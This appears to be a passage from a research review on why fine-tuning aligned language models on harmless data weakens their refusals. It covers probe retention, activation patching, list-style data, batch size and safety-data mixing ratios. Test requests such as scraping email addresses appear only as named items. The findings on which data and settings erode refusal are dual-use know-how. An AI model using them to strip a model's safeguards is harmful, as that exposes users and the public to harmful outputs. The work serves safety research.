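One measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original models scored at least 0.998 at both positions, which leaves little room to compare them, so Cao and colleagues also measured how far apart the two groups of scores were:

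$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma},\qquad \text{retention}=\frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean score of a group and $\sigma$ is the spread of scores within the groups. A retention of 1 means the frozen probe separates the groups as well as it did before fine-tuning. Each model's figure is the median over the layers in the second half of the network, excluding the last few.

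In all 138 models, including the most compliant (a Ministral-8B model trained on Code-Alpaca), retention at the last token of the request was between 0.97 and 1.13, and AUROC was at least 0.9987. Retention had almost no relation to the rise in harmful compliance. Where refusal had weakened, training moved the representations by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request, but the separation that the probe measures remained.

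The results were very different at the last token of the chat template, where median retention was 0.38 in the 84 models whose refusal had weakened by the 10-point standard and 0.87 in the other 54. With the original model's cutoff, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the weakened models, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. It never flagged a harmless request in any fine-tuned model. Only the harmful requests had moved, toward the harmless side.

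A retention of 0.38 is a large loss, but the two groups remain well separated, with an AUROC of at least 0.981 at this position in every model. In the weakened models, the gap between the mean scores fell to a median of 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. For example, if the original gap was 10 and the spread 1, $d'$ would fall from 10 to 5.3/1.3, or about 4.1. That is a retention of 0.41, and groups that far apart still hardly overlap.

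Individual requests show the same contrast between the two positions. The next table shows three of them over the course of the Alpaca run of Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones.

| Request | End of request | End of template | Reply after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| list tools for scraping email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | complied |
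| explain how to steal personal information for fraud | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | refused |
| explain how to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | declined with a warning |

The model still declined the bacteria request after it moved most of the way to the harmless side, so the score at the end of the template doesn't determine the reply, though the two are strongly related. Across the weakened models, harmful requests that the model answered had a median score of 0.39 at the end of the template, compared with 0.62 for those it refused. At the end of the request, the median for the answered ones was still 0.95.

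Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between the rise in harmful compliance and retention at the end of the template was −0.87. Among fine-tuned versions of a single model, it ranged from −0.93 to −0.69. OLMo-2-13B, the one model whose refusals weakened after training on GSM8K, fits this pattern. Its retention after GSM8K was 1.04 at the end of the request but 0.20 to 0.23 at the end of the template, the lowest of all the LoRA runs. But the retention level at which refusal weakens differs between models. Qwen3-32B's retention was 0.57 to 0.76 and its compliance rose by 11 to 20 points, while five Gemma-3-12B runs had lower retention, 0.42 to 0.50, and their compliance rose by at most 8 points. A developer could use retention to rank fine-tuned versions of one model, but not to predict a compliance rate.

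The representation also changed before most of the behavior did. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention had fallen to 0.50 by step 25 of 200, close to its final value of 0.45. At that point, harmful compliance had made less than half of its eventual rise. This order is consistent with the change at this token causing the loss of refusal, but some other effect of training could have caused both.

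### What else the probes might measure

Training on any set of answers will disturb the last token of the template, where each answer begins. Cao and colleagues measured this general disturbance with a control unrelated to harm, a frozen probe for whether a request was longer than usual for its group. This length probe also lost separation at the end of the template, and lost somewhat more where refusal had weakened. The harmfulness probe followed refusal much more closely. For all eight original models, it retained less separation in every fine-tuned version with weakened refusal than in any version whose refusal had not weakened. The same was true of the length probe for only two of the eight.

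The table gives median retention for the main probe, the control and several other checks.

| Probe or test requests | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | End of template, refusal weakened | End of template, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| main frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| new probe for each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
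| pairs of equal length | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| XSTest prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| request length (control) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

A new probe recovers part of what the frozen probe loses at the end of the template, so the loss there comes partly from a change in how the model represents the information and partly from a real reduction in separation.

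The most important qualification is that the probes worked less well on requests from other sources. Even in the original models, they separated two further sets of harmful requests from two further sets of ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96. At the usual cutoff, the probe at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests. The nearly perfect scores in the main test must therefore depend partly on differences between AdvBench and Dolly that are unrelated to harm.

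One such difference could be how requests end. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the last token of the instruction. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the measurement mostly reflected which token came last. In the data used to find the direction, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word rather than punctuation, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. A probe that detected punctuation would easily keep working after fine-tuning, whether or not the model still recognized harm.

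Matching requests by length doesn't rule this out. The XSTest comparison is less vulnerable to it because it compares harmless prompts that sound risky with contrasting unsafe ones, and retention at the end of the request was still 0.96 where refusal had weakened. The distinction between harmful and harmless requests does seem to survive ordinary fine-tuning, but the 0.84 figure from unfamiliar sources is probably a better guide to how much of it survives than the 1.03 from the main test.

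### Reversing the damage

If a model still recognizes harmful requests, it should be possible to restore its refusals without teaching it much. Guo and colleagues tried this in several ways. First they looked inside a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that had received extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, before and after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. At the position where the reply begins, they converted the output of every layer $\ell$, not just the last, into scores for possible next tokens and calculated a refusal margin:

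$$m_\ell=\max_{t\in\mathcal R} z_{\ell,t}-\max_{t\in\mathcal C} z_{\ell,t}$$

Here $z_{\ell,t}$ is the score of token $t$, $\mathcal R$ is a set of tokens typical of refusals, and $\mathcal C$ is a set typical of compliance. A positive margin means the refusal tokens score higher than the compliance tokens.

Before the Alpaca training, the refusal score rose through the later layers and overtook the compliance score. After the training, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and reached a higher level, so the refusal score never overtook it. This suggests that the model still had a tendency to refuse, but a stronger tendency to answer outweighed it. However, Guo and colleagues report these scores only for harmful requests. Without scores for harmless requests, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in the refusal score is a response to harm.

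They then tested cause and effect with activation patching, which replaces part of one model's internal state with that of another. While the fine-tuned model processed a harmful request, they overwrote its representation at one layer with the one from the safety-trained copy. If $m$ is the margin at the end, the effect of patching layer $\ell$ is

$$E_\ell=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m_{\text{safety-trained}}-m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

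so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Patching the last layer recovered 96.9% of the refusal margin. The reverse patch, from the fine-tuned model into the safety-trained one, made the margin negative.

Guo and colleagues conclude that refusal fails mainly at the last layer, but the 96.9% is weak evidence for that. After the last layer, the model only rescales the representation and converts it into token scores, so replacing that layer's output replaces almost everything that determines the first token. This would restore refusal wherever in the network the damage had occurred. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat the effect of a patch at this depth as the upper limit against which to measure other patches.

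The smaller effects at earlier layers are more informative. They suggest that the later layers of the fine-tuned model no longer turned a healthy representation into a refusal, although those layers could also use the unpatched representations of other tokens. Cao and colleagues found that the loss at the end of the template began earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. Most of their models were trained with LoRA on the attention matrices alone, which may explain some of the difference.

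After training on 100 ordinary examples had made the model comply with more harmful requests, retraining it on only 10 safety examples brought harmful compliance on HEx-PHI back to 0%. After 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Ten refusals cannot cover all 11 categories in HEx-PHI, so the model must have extended them to kinds of request it had not seen in the retraining. That would be easy if it already grouped harmful requests together.

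A model that had learned to refuse everything would also give harmful responses 0% of the time. Guo and colleagues report no test of over-refusal after the repair, so a rate of 0% doesn't show that the model was distinguishing between requests. Most scores on general exams changed little, but in the fully fine-tuned Llama and Qwen copies that had started with about 10,000 safety examples, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell by 11 and 13 points.

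Guo and colleagues also restored some refusals without training, by starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In two damaged Llama copies, harmful compliance fell from 85.7% to 34.9% and from 59.6% to 2.1%. The researchers take this as a sign that the safety-relevant representations are intact. But supplying "I apologize" had a similar effect on a Llama 2 base model with no safety training, so the result may show only that models rarely go on to help after an apology.

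*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner recovery experiment, though not on safety. The researchers trained a new model on facts about 100,000 invented people and then on questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the first set fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They took copies of the model from different points in this last stage, retrained them on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to almost 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy from the end of training. The retraining had not included the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept the facts and lost only the ability to produce them when asked.

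Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. To test refusal in a comparable way, researchers would repair a model by training it on refusals of a few kinds of harmful request, then test it on other kinds and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Detection without refusal in audio models

Roh and colleagues reach the same conclusion for models that take speech as input, claiming that these models still detect harmful content after ordinary fine-tuning but stop refusing it. To support the claim about refusal, they computed a direction in each of two models by comparing the representations of requests the original model had refused with those of requests it had answered. After fine-tuning on recordings, Audio Flamingo 3's average position along this direction in a late layer fell from about 186 to about 34 in one run and about 8 in another, and harmful compliance was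 higher in the second run. The direction is less reliable in Qwen2.5-Omni because the original model had complied with only one of the 520 requests used to compute it.

Because training left the audio encoder unchanged, Roh and colleagues infer that the model still recognises harmful requests, but they did not measure this directly. The language model receives the same encoded sound as before, but it may no longer separate harmful from harmless requests once it has processed that sound.

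Their test of a safety prompt is better evidence. They gave three fine-tuned models a system prompt that told them to refuse harmful requests, and compliance with spoken AdvBench requests fell from 65.58% to 0% in Kimi-Audio, from 24.42% to 0% in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.09% to 0.58% in Qwen2.5-Omni. To refuse only harmful requests, a model must be able to tell which ones are harmful. But as with the repair by Guo and colleagues, the figures don't show whether the models still answered harmless requests.

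Roh and colleagues also state that fine-tuning text models overwrites both detection and refusal. They did not test this, and Cao and colleagues' probe results contradict it.

### Which form of forgetting survives

The strong form of the hypothesis predicts that a model whose refusals have weakened will also be worse at separating harmful from harmless requests. In their main test, Cao and colleagues found no such decline in any of the 84 models with weakened refusals, and they found a modest decline on unfamiliar requests. A large decline would have been surprising, because Lee and colleagues found that base models without safety training separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as the chat models built on them. Most of the distinction therefore comes from pretraining, and a short run on ordinary data would have to undo part of that pretraining to weaken it.

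A probe shows what someone can read from a representation, but the model may not use that information. The steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that aligned models use the harmfulness representation when they judge harm. Cao and colleagues did not repeat these experiments on their fine-tuned models, so a weakened model could still represent the distinction without using it. Researchers could settle this by asking such a model whether a request is harmful, then changing the representation to see whether the answer changes.

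Cao and colleagues also probed only models of up to 32 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning on English data, and did not test reinforcement learning. They found the usual pattern in the reasoning model they had left out of their main results. After instruction-style training, its retention was 1.01 to 1.04 at the end of the request and 0.60 to 0.70 at the end of the template. It remains unclear how this model's refusals changed.

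Harsher training may do more damage to a model's ability to recognise harmful requests. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Guo and colleagues' Llama model lost most of its measured general knowledge, which they attribute to ordinary catastrophic forgetting. No probe results exist for models in that state, so it is unknown whether they still recognise harm.

For milder fine-tuning, only the weaker form of the hypothesis still fits the evidence. The model keeps the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which it mostly learned in pretraining, but loses part of what safety training added, namely the link from that distinction to the first words of a refusal. Even "forgetting" may be too strong a word for this, since the readout from Guo and colleagues suggests that the tendency to refuse remains but is outweighed by a stronger tendency to answer.

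## Tests on which the four explanations disagree

Fine-tuned models mostly still recognize harmful requests, and any of the four explanations could account for why they answer more of them. To choose between the explanations, researchers have to change the data, the training or the test in a way that leads to different predictions. The table lists four such changes and what each explanation, in its simplest form, predicts.

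| Change | Similarity | Instruction-following | Style | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on examples unlike harmful ones | little damage | same damage, because the examples still show requests being met | less damage only if the chosen examples also differ in form | same damage |
| Change the format and keep the content | depends on whether the new format brings the gradients closer to those of harmful answers | more damage if task questions become open requests, none if only the answers look different | large change | little change |
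| Test in the style of the training data, then in another | no firm prediction | equal rise in both | much larger rise in the matching style | equal rise in both |
| Train longer or harder | more damage from similar data, little from dissimilar data | more damage, as long as the data contain no refusals | damage levels off once the model has learned the style | more damage from any data |

For the third change, Xiao and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests rose most in the matching style but also rose in other styles, so none of these predictions is completely correct.

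### Training on the examples least like harmful ones

If the similarity explanation is right, a model trained on the examples least like harmful ones should keep refusing harmful requests. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on such examples, and its harmful compliance still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Choosing the least similar examples prevented about a third of the rise, so similarity affects how badly refusal fails but isn't necessary for it to fail.

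He et al. found only 3.8% in what looks like the same experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both teams used the same training recipe, so it cannot explain the gap, but several other things differed.

The model is one difference between the studies by He et al. and Guo et al. He et al. found that random Alpaca examples did about twice as much damage to Llama-3-8B and the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat as to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the most resistant model they tried. They also used a stricter measure, counting only answers with the top harmfulness score and telling the judge to mark down repetitive or vague answers, while Guo et al. counted every answer that their judge labeled unsafe.

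These differences raise or lower the results for random and selected examples alike, so comparing the two within each study makes more sense. Odds suit this comparison better than percentages, because a fall from 13% cannot exceed 13 points. At 76.2%, a model gives 3.2 harmful answers for every answer that isn't harmful, and at 52.7% it gives 1.1, so the odds have fallen by a factor of 2.9. The table lists this factor for every such comparison. Two of the Llama-3.1 copies had received extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000.

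| Model | Ranking | Random 100 | Lowest-ranked 100 | Odds fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | He and colleagues, two-sided | 13.0% | 3.8% | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | Guo and colleagues, main method | 76.2% | 52.7% | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 safety examples | Guo and colleagues, main method | 83.0% | 54.2% | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 safety examples | Guo and colleagues, main method | 63.4% | 54.6% | 1.4 |
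| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | Guo and colleagues, second method | 76.2% | 66.7% | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 safety examples | Guo and colleagues, second method | 83.0% | 61.8% | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 safety examples | Guo and colleagues, second method | 63.4% | 70.6% | 0.7 |

Compared by odds, the two studies roughly agree for the main method. Choosing low-conflict examples cut the odds of a harmful answer three- or fourfold in three of the four cases. The similarity view does not explain why ordinary Alpaca examples did more damage in one study than in the other.

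In the last row, the supposedly safer examples did more damage than random ones. Chance may explain some of that. Elsewhere in their paper, Guo and colleagues report separate figures for the same three copies after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and these differ from the random results above by as much as 4 points. Even so, a ranking that identifies safe examples for one copy of a model but not for another is not measuring a fixed property of the examples.

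There are two more reasons to be cautious about the 3.8%. First, He et al. removed refusals from Alpaca by searching for stock phrases. Any refusals the search missed would tend to rank among the lowest 100 and, as with the lowest-scoring examples in *DataShield*, could have taught the model to refuse. Second, when the harmful reference examples came from hate speech instead of illegal activities, the lowest-ranked examples gave 11.1%, hardly better than random.

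### A ranking that failed

The two studies also ranked the examples differently. Guo and colleagues describe their main method as comparing each example's gradient only with those of harmful answers. This one-sided method is closer to the ranking that failed in the earlier study, where the lowest-ranked 100 Alpaca examples did more damage (53.1%) than the highest-ranked 100 (46.6%). He and colleagues suspect that the one-sided measure misses some other factor.

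That factor may be what harmful answers and refusals have in common. Split their gradients into a common part $u$ and a part $v$ on which they differ:

$$g_{\text{harm}} = u+v,\qquad g_{\text{safe}} = u-v$$

For a training example with gradient $g$, the one-sided score is $g\cdot u+g\cdot v$, while the two-sided score is $2\,g\cdot v$. Only $v$ affects the balance between answering and refusing. If examples vary much more along $u$ than along $v$, the one-sided score mostly ranks them by $g\cdot u$, which is irrelevant to that balance. For instance, an example with $g\cdot u=0.10$ and $g\cdot v=-0.02$ gets a one-sided score of 0.08, which looks dangerous, although training on it favors refusal. An example with the signs reversed scores −0.08, which looks safe, although training on it favors compliance.

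This explains a poor ordering but not the amount of damage. If the ranking were close to random, both ends should have done about as much harm as random examples, which gave 13.0%, but both did more than three times as much. A possible reason is that any strong selection rule picks examples that are alike in some way, and similar examples may do more harm than varied ones. The lowest two-sided examples were presumably alike too and did little damage, but they were alike in pushing toward refusal.

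The ranking did work as expected for Guo and colleagues, whose lowest-ranked examples did less damage than random ones in all three copies. They say their highest-ranked examples broke safety to a comparable degree but report no figures for them, so readers can't tell how much of the range between safe and damaging examples the ranking captured.

### Keeping the content and changing the form

He et al. rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, without changing the requests or the substance of the answers. Harmful compliance after training was 13.0% with the original answers and 55.5% with the lists. The style view predicts this increase. The instruction-following view cannot explain it, because both versions show the same requests being met, and the simplest fragility view cannot explain it either, because the amount of training was the same.

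A defender of the similarity view could reply that answers laid out as lists have gradients closer to those of harmful answers, many of which are also lists. This is untested because He and colleagues did not report the scores of the rewritten examples. The rewriting also made the answers more alike, which would matter if uniformity itself does damage.

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, made the opposite change to the form of the answers, bringing them closer to the model's usual style. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat each request with the original answer as a reference and had it write its own version. Then they fine-tuned the model with LoRA on either the original answers or the model's versions. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests to which the model replied without a stock refusal phrase, which was 0.2%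 before training.

| Training data | Original answers | Model's own wording |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | 18.3% | 3.7% |
| LIMA | 18.7% | 5.6% |
| OpenHermes | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| GSM8K | 17.9% | 12.9% |

On the first three datasets, the change of wording removed at least two-thirds of the damage, although the model still trained on examples of requests being answered. A general readiness to comply can therefore explain only a minor part of these results. Consistent with this, OpenHermes's original answers did the least damage, even though Yang and colleagues used 20,000 of them, ten times as many as for Alpaca. Most OpenHermes answers came from GPT-4 and are probably closer to a chat model's own style than Alpaca's are.

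The scoring weakens this evidence because it searches for stock refusal phrases. A model trained on its own wording will keep those phrases, while one trained on Alpaca's terse answers may refuse in words the search misses. Part of the gap could therefore be a change in how the model refuses, not how often it refuses. The rewriting may also have added warnings to some answers, which would act as a small amount of safety data.

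A fragility account also remains possible. The model already gives its own wording a high probability, so answers rewritten in that wording produce small gradients and may move the weights less. Yang and colleagues found that training on the rewritten answers also preserved general helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares answers with those of an older model, the win rate fell from 66.0% to 27.6% after training on the original Alpaca answers, but only to 65.1% after training on the rewritten ones. The rewritten data may have preserved refusal because they changed the model less overall.

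GSM8K is the only dataset in the table where most of the damage remains. For mathematics, Yang and colleagues kept the original answer whenever the model's version reached a different result, so some of the data kept its old wording. That may not be the whole reason, and for style to explain the GSM8K figure, it would have to be the style of something other than the answers.

Training a model on its own wording does not always preserve refusal, either. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports that repeated training on a model's own outputs left refusal intact in preliminary runs with random harmless prompts, but weakened it with some other sets of prompts.

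Eiras and colleagues saw more compliance with harmful requests when they rewrote task questions as open instructions. The instruction-following and style explanations both predict this, but an explanation based on subject matter does not.

### Lists or narrowness

Lists are common among damaging examples, so the list format may be the cause. Hsiung and colleagues considered another possibility, that a set of examples does damage when its members closely resemble one another, whatever they look like. They grouped the examples in each dataset by the model's representations of them and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a single group. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on the 100 examples that most resembled harmful ones. The table gives the share of answers to HEx-PHI requests that a classifier labeled harmful, which was zero before fine-tuning.

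| Dataset | Most similar to harmful examples | Most similar to one another |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 40.67% | 56.33% |
| Dolly | 52.33% | 68.67% |

So resemblance to harm was not the best predictor of damage. But the Alpaca group consisted of requests for lists, such as tips for staying healthy and strategies for motivation, so that comparison cannot separate the effect of narrowness from that of the list format. The Dolly group is more useful because it included short sorting tasks, such as saying which musicians are DJs and which are singers, and questions such as the names of the oceans. These answers have no numbered steps and read nothing like instructions for a crime, but they still give one item after another, so a skeptic could call them another kind of list.

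Hsiung and colleagues tested one group per dataset and did not report how much repeat runs varied. Their figures for the examples most similar to harmful ones also differ greatly from those in the original study. With the same model and training recipe, He and colleagues found more than twice as much damage from Alpaca as from Dolly, whereas Hsiung and colleagues found more from Dolly. The two studies used different test requests, judges and numbers of harmful reference examples. A 16-point gap in single comparisons is therefore suggestive at best.

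If the instruction-following view is right, varied requests should do more damage than narrow data. The style view implies the opposite, because narrow data shows the model one form again and again. Hsiung's figures support the style view, as does the finding by Xiao and colleagues that varied wording caused the smallest overall rise.

The reason may also be purely geometric. Training on 100 examples for five passes in batches of 20 takes 25 updates. Suppose each update moves the weights the same distance. If all the updates point in the same direction, the weights end 25 times that distance from where they began, but if the directions are unrelated, the updates partly cancel and the weights end only about $\sqrt{25}=5$ times that distance away. Similar examples produce similar gradients, so a narrow set could carry the model further from its safety training without teaching it any particular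 style. Fragility would then explain the same result.

A narrow dataset is not enough by itself to damage refusal. GSM8K is very narrow, yet training on it left refusal intact in seven of the eight models that Cao and colleagues tested. The damage may also require that the data consist of open-ended requests or that the training be harsh.

### Training longer or harder

If the fragility view is right, more training should do more damage, whatever the data. Guo and colleagues trained six models (the released versions of Llama and Qwen, and the copies of each with extra safety training) on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. Using 5,000 examples rather than 100 raised harmful compliance in all six models with LoRA, but lowered it in five of the six with full fine-tuning.

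The full fine-tuning results probably reflect the limits of the measurement more than the models' refusal behavior. After 100 examples, these models were already complying with 60% to 86% of the requests, so compliance had limited room to rise further, and the longer training badly damaged their general ability. Training harsh enough to bring every model to such a level does not help distinguish the explanations.

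A better test is to train for longer on data that should be safe. He and colleagues did this with their lowest-ranked Alpaca examples. One pass brought Llama-2-7B-Chat to 7.3% and five passes to 6.5%, so the extra training did not raise the result. Halving the batch size from 20 to 10 had a much larger effect, raising the result of a single pass from 7.3% to 23.5%. He and colleagues report no spread for these runs, and they list the batch size of the five-pass run as 20 in one place and 10 in another. Still, together with the GSM8K runs in which compliance stayed flat for 200 steps, these results are evidence against the idea that any training weakens refusal if it goes on long enough. They support the weaker claim that the same harmless examples can be safe under one training setting and damaging under another.

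### Rivals or links in a chain

The explanations conflict less than their usual presentation suggests. Take the earlier approximation for how training shifts the balance between a harmful answer and a refusal, and let $d(h)=g_{\text{harm}}(h)-g_{\text{safe}}(h)$ for a harmful request $h$. Writing each dot product as two lengths and a cosine gives

$$\Delta(h)\approx \eta\sum_i \lVert g(z_i)\rVert\;\lVert d(h)\rVert\;\cos\theta_i(h)$$

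where $\theta_i(h)$ is the angle between the gradient of training example $z_i$ and $d(h)$.

The cosine corresponds to the similarity view. The length of $d(h)$ measures how sensitive the balance between refusing and complying with that request is to changes in the weights, which is one form of fragility. The learning rate $\eta$ and the number of examples in the sum represent the strength of training. The length of $g(z_i)$ is large when the target answer is unlike what the model would have written, so it reflects an unfamiliar style. The model gives a harmful answer when the total shift exceeds the original margin in favor of refusal.

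Because these quantities multiply, reducing any one of them should reduce the damage. Experiments roughly support this, since low-conflict examples, familiar wording and gentler first training steps each helped. None of these results shows that the other factors are unimportant. The formula may also explain why rankings by similarity work only moderately well. He and colleagues rescaled all gradients before comparing them, so their score leaves out the size of each example's gradient. The formula comes from an approximation, so it is only a guide.

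The similarity explanation is also compatible with the instruction-following and style explanations, because it leaves open why a harmless example and a harmful answer should push the weights in related directions. The reason might be that both carry out a request, or that both share a form, such as opening with the first item of a list. These two reasons lead to different predictions. If the shared feature is carrying out requests, the cosine should be positive for nearly every harmful request. If it is a form of answer, the cosine should be large for requests that call for that form and small for others.

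In *DataShield*, Zhang and colleagues place the loss of safety late in the model's processing. They report that harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable after harmless fine-tuning, and they attribute the loss to a stronger tendency to comply. All four explanations are meant to account for that tendency, so this attribution doesn't help choose among them. Cao and colleagues also found the distinction intact at the end of the request, but they leave open how the model gets from there to the first word of its answer.

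### An experiment that would separate them

Most existing comparisons change several things at once. Rewriting answers as lists also makes them more uniform, and swapping Alpaca for GSM8K changes the subject, format, variety and wording. A factorial experiment would vary each feature independently and train on every combination.

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Content | cooking and housekeeping | school mathematics |
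| Format | questions with one checkable answer | open-ended requests |
| Diversity | one type of request | twenty types |
| Answer style | short answers in an unfamiliar layout | the model's own wording |

This gives 16 training sets. All should have the same number of examples and similar answer lengths, and the researchers should remove every refusal, including any the model writes itself. The LoRA settings of Cao and colleagues (200 steps of 8 examples) would be sensible because they produced large differences between datasets without pushing every model to the maximum score.

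Four models would be a reasonable minimum. OLMo-2-13B should be one of them, because it lost its refusals after training on GSM8K and the others did not. With five seeds, the design needs 320 runs. Hawkins and colleagues evaluated 357 models, though theirs were smaller. Each feature splits a model's 80 runs into two groups of 40. If repeat runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is small enough to detect the effects at issue.

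The researchers would test every model on harmful requests written in each of the training formats, and on harmless requests that look alarming, to measure over-refusal. Two judges from different developers would label the answers, and people would check a sample. The researchers would also record each training set's two-sided gradient score before training and how far the weights moved afterwards.

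If the instruction-following view is right, training on open-ended and varied requests should do the most damage, harmful compliance should rise in every format while over-refusal falls, and the wording of the answers should hardly matter. If the style view is right, putting the training answers in the model's own wording should remove most of the damage, and the rest should be concentrated in harmful requests that resemble the training data. Over-refusal should fall mainly for harmless requests that sound alarming and share the training data's format. If the similarity view is right, the gradient scores should predict the order of the 16 sets within each model, including any reversal between OLMo-2-13B and the others. If the fragility view is right, the differences between sets should largely disappear after controlling for how far the weights moved.

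Training a model on answers in its own wording changes its style less than training on unfamiliar answers, and probably also moves its weights less. If the model kept refusing harmful requests after this training, either difference could explain the result. Researchers could separate the two by continuing to train on the model's own wording until the weights had moved as far as they did with the unfamiliar answers. If the model still refused, the smaller weight movement could not have been what preserved refusal.

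## What the explanations imply for mixing safety data into training

Each explanation implies a different way to fine-tune an aligned model on ordinary data while keeping its refusals. If some harmless examples weaken refusals because they resemble harmful ones, the developer should remove those examples. If refusals weaken because every answer in the dataset grants the user's request, the developer should include some refusals. On the style view, the refused requests should also have the same wording and format as the rest of the data. If refusal is simply fragile, gentler training may help more than any change to the data.

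Most of the experiments involve safety data mixing, which means adding refusals to the training data. Every explanation gives some reason to expect this to help, because the training loss then depends again on the probability of refusing. The success of mixing is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation, and comparing which mixtures work best is more informative.

### Why a small share can be enough

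In the simple model of compliance, where the probability of an answer is $\sigma(C-R(x))$, answered requests push $C$ up and refused ones push it down. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the training examples are refused harmful requests with pull toward refusal $R_h$, and the rest are answered ordinary requests with pull $R_o$. Then $C$ stops moving when

$$(1-f)\bigl(1-\sigma(C-R_o)\bigr)=f\,\sigma(C-R_h)$$

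If both probabilities are small, the solution is approximately

$$C\approx\frac{R_o+R_h}{2}+\frac12\ln\frac{1-f}{f}$$

The next table reuses the invented values $R_o=-4$, $R_h=6$, and $R=3$ for a harmless but alarming request. At the start, $C$ is 3 and the model answers 5% of harmful requests and 50% of alarming ones.

| Share of refusals | $C$ settles at | Harmful answered | Harmless but alarming answered |
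|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 | 6% | 58% |
| 3% | 2.8 | 4% | 44% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2% | 29% |

If the data contains no refusals, nothing stops $C$ from rising. Making refusals 1% of the data is enough to keep harmful compliance near its original level, because each refusal lowers $C$ more as the model becomes more compliant. Raising the share to 10% improves safety by only about 4 more points and halves the number of harmless but alarming-sounding requests the model answers. Real training can also change $R(x)$, so depending on the mixture, the result may avoid this trade-off or be worse.

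### How much safety data

The usual starting point is to make safety examples about 3% of the training data, a figure that comes from Bianchi and colleagues. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with the first 100, and 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4% to 4.8% of the combined data) reduced them substantially. General ability hardly changed, with BoolQ accuracy at 77.2% without safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 examples. But with 2,000 examples (9% of the combined data), the model over-refused, rejecting more than half of the harmless test questions.

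These were base models from 2023, so they had to learn to refuse from the safety data. An aligned model already refuses harmful requests, so the mixture only has to preserve that behavior.

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested aligned models with a smaller share of safety data, one safety example for every 100 ordinary ones. They used LoRA to train three models for one epoch on each of seven tasks, including GSM8K, medical exam questions, programming and translation. They drew the safety examples from one of two public collections, Aegis or BeaverTails, either at random or with their own selection method. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, according to a safety classifier, averaged over the seven tasks and three test sets.

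| Model | No safety data | Aegis, random | Aegis, selected | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 59.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 50.1 | 12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8 | 37.8 | 30.0 | 88.3 | 62.4 |

Random examples from Aegis cut harmful compliance by more than half in Llama and Mistral and by about a quarter in Qwen. The same number from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than training without any safety data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to low-quality examples in BeaverTails. Their method chose only from harmful requests paired with refusals, so the random draws were probably less clean. But that doesn't fully explain the result, because another method that kept only refusals, and balanced them across kinds of harm, still left Llama's harmful compliance at 27.9%, compared with 20.2% without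 safety data.

The benefit also varied by task. Mixing in random Aegis examples lowered Mistral's harmful compliance from 90.3% to 27.9% after training on GSM8K, but only from 81.9% to 80.7% after training on the programming data.

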